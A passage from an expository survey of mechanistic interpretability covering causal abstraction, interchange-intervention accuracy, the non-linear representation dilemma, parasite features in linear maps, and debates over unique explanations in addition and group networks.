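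### Causal abstraction

Swaps like these are the basis of causal abstraction, a formal standard for when a network implements an algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a series of steps with intermediate values, such as a carry, and chooses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher then runs the algorithm on the base input, but replaces one intermediate value with its value from the source run, and does the same in the network with the activations that supposedly hold that value. The share of cases in which the two answers agree is the interchange-intervention accuracy. If they always agree, the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network.

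A network rarely stores such a value in one neuron. Researchers therefore apply an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They then swap one of the new coordinates, undo the map and run the remaining layers. Most use linear maps, usually rotations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers have questioned linear maps both as too permissive and as needlessly restrictive.

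Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined what happens without this restriction. They proved that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a finite or countable set.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- Every answer is reachable from every layer.
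- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

An absurd algorithm for addition mod 59 shows why. It splits a into an even part and a remainder v, which is 1 if a is odd and 0 if a is even. It then adds the even part to b and adds v, which always gives a + b. For 10 + 3, v is 0. Swapping in v = 1 from the sum 7 + 20 changes the answer from 13 to 14.

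Now take any network that adds correctly and keeps a and b distinct in its hidden layer. A map can make it match the algorithm in three steps:

1. For each real input, the map turns the hidden state into the value of v and a tag that identifies the input. No two inputs share a hidden state, so this is possible.
2. The swap turns "0, tag of 10 + 3" into "1, tag of 10 + 3". No real input produces this combination.
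3. Because no input uses the combination, the inverse map can send it to any free hidden state. Choose one extremely close to the hidden state of 11 + 3, for which the rest of the network gives 14.

Every swap now changes the answer as the algorithm predicts, although the network may never have computed whether a is odd. The map acts as a lookup table that supplies the missing algorithm.

### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

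This map exists in theory, but it might be impossible to learn from examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained increasingly flexible maps, from single neurons to linear maps to reversible neural networks.

In the main task, the network receives two pairs of short vectors. The correct answer is yes if the vectors match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. One candidate algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results. With linear maps, this algorithm fitted the third layer much worse than the earlier layers, which seems to show where the network represents the two equalities. With nonlinear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible map reached more than 80 percent interchange-intervention accuracy even on a network with random weights.

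They also tested the Pythia language models on a task in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. The models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, but nonlinear maps could still align them with an algorithm for it. On untrained models of every size, these alignments scored 100 percent. A high score on a network that cannot do the task must come from the map. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task.

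An algorithm that stores only the first vector stayed near 50 percent with every kind of map, although a perfect map exists according to the theorem. Sutter and colleagues think their reversible networks were too small to learn it. On the language task, the maps also failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the map's training data. Testing a map on new kinds of input therefore helps show whether it has merely memorized the right changes.

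Linear maps provided better evidence. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues found this pattern suggestive but could not turn it into a formal argument for linear maps.

### Linear maps can also mislead

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a related failure with linear maps in two-digit addition, using Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets over 99 percent of such sums right. The schoolbook algorithm records whether the ones digits add up to more than 9 and, if so, adds one to the tens digit. Replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

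Rotations alone could not locate the carry in this model, but a rotation followed by a general linear map on two coordinates could. The swaps then changed the answers as predicted. By the usual standard, this would show that the model computes a carry there.

The researchers then deleted those two dimensions. Accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12 percent on average. The map had combined two unrelated directions in the model, one that distinguished sums with a carry from sums without one and another that moved the answer up or down by ten. The same method worked for steps other than ten, which no addition algorithm would use. The deletion is strong evidence but not conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

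### Ways to narrow the choice

One response is to restrict the maps and justify the restriction. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is an independent reason to expect linear encoding. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability papers should state the assumptions they rely on to infer a mechanism from their evidence. For causal abstraction, the main assumption is that the match between activations and algorithm still holds under intervention.

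Some changes of coordinates are harmless. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, assume that each concept occupies its own block of coordinates. They prove that any invertible change within blocks, followed by a reshuffling of the coordinates, preserves every abstraction built on those blocks, as long as the researcher tracks where each block went. Any other change breaks at least one abstraction. In the Clock, the sine and cosine at one frequency could form a block, and rotating its axes would not change the effect of replacing the whole block.

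Mixing blocks is different because it can complicate interventions, even if no information is lost. For example, two bits can be rewritten as their XOR and the second bit. The first bit can still be recovered, but setting it to 0 now means copying the second new coordinate into the first, so what was a simple intervention now depends on the current state.

Another response is to choose the shortest explanation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) measures an explanation's quality by its description length and gives conditions under which simpler representations guarantee better explanations. However, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that a short description of the weights that matter on an input isn't the same as a short description of the computation, and that nobody has a principled general measure of how simple a component's computation is.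 In the XOR network, the number of neurons doesn't distinguish PQ from RS. A preference for shorter descriptions might also favour "either, not both" over the counting account, although the counting account predicts more.

New interventions can be more decisive if they test rival accounts against each other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found "social" activity in a dead fish. It reports that common interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialized networks, and argues for testing each finding against explicit alternatives. The swaps in the XOR example did this and ruled out three of the four logical accounts.

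An account of a mechanism should predict what happens when part of the mechanism breaks, which is a good reason to count those swaps, even though they created states that never occur in normal operation. Someone who cares only about how the network computes XOR on real inputs could call its response to P = 0 and Q = 1 irrelevant, and all four accounts would then fit. But one of them, "early answer", implies that deleting Q does no harm. In the circuit PQ, deleting Q makes the network answer 1 for the inputs 1, 1.

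Some researchers are willing to accept several explanations of the same network. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may not need to be unique if the aim is to predict or control a network, but that the lack of a unique explanation is a problem if the aim is to understand it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often find one circuit that produces a behaviour and then present it as the only one.

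Multiple explanations are easier to accept when they make the same predictions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis of circuits in larger models and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less so when it was confident.

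Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more optimistic in *A mathematical philosophy of explanations in mechanistic interpretability*. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations, and that how well a proposed explanation fits a network is well defined. This is compatible with the enumeration results, since two explanations can fit a network equally well even when fit is well defined.

### Addition and group networks

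The theorem about unrestricted maps applies to many of the networks in these disputes, but not directly to a plain network that adds the embeddings of a and b from one shared table. Such a network has the same hidden state for 10 + 3 and 3 + 10, so no map from that state can recover whether a is odd. The theorem still applies if we treat the two orders as a single input, but only to algorithms that also ignore the order.

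The theorem does little to undermine these accounts, because none of them depends on a trained nonlinear map. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, a linear map that the task fixes in advance. Their formula for the logits has only five fitted weights, too few to encode a lookup table. Compact proofs also guard against lookup tables, because a proof that relied on a table of all inputs would save no computation over checking every input.

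The enumeration results are closer to the group case. In the main S5 network of Chughtai and colleagues, removing the sign irrep did little damage. A search based only on accuracy would probably count the network with and without its seven sign neurons as two circuits. These would not be rival explanations, because the same account covers both circuits and what the sign neurons add.

Each coset test corresponds to one matrix entry, so the two are related much like the logical and counting accounts of XOR. The ρ-set account predicts more than the coset account because it also specifies the neurons' weights.

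The Clock and the Pizza are not compatible in this way as descriptions of the same circle in the same network. In Model A, the Pizza formula fits each isolated circle's logits much better than the Clock formula does. Model B is less settled, but mainly because some experiments are missing, not because several explanations pass every possible test.

For many of the S5 networks that Wu and colleagues trained, however, neither the coset account nor the ρ-set account gave a useful bound on accuracy.
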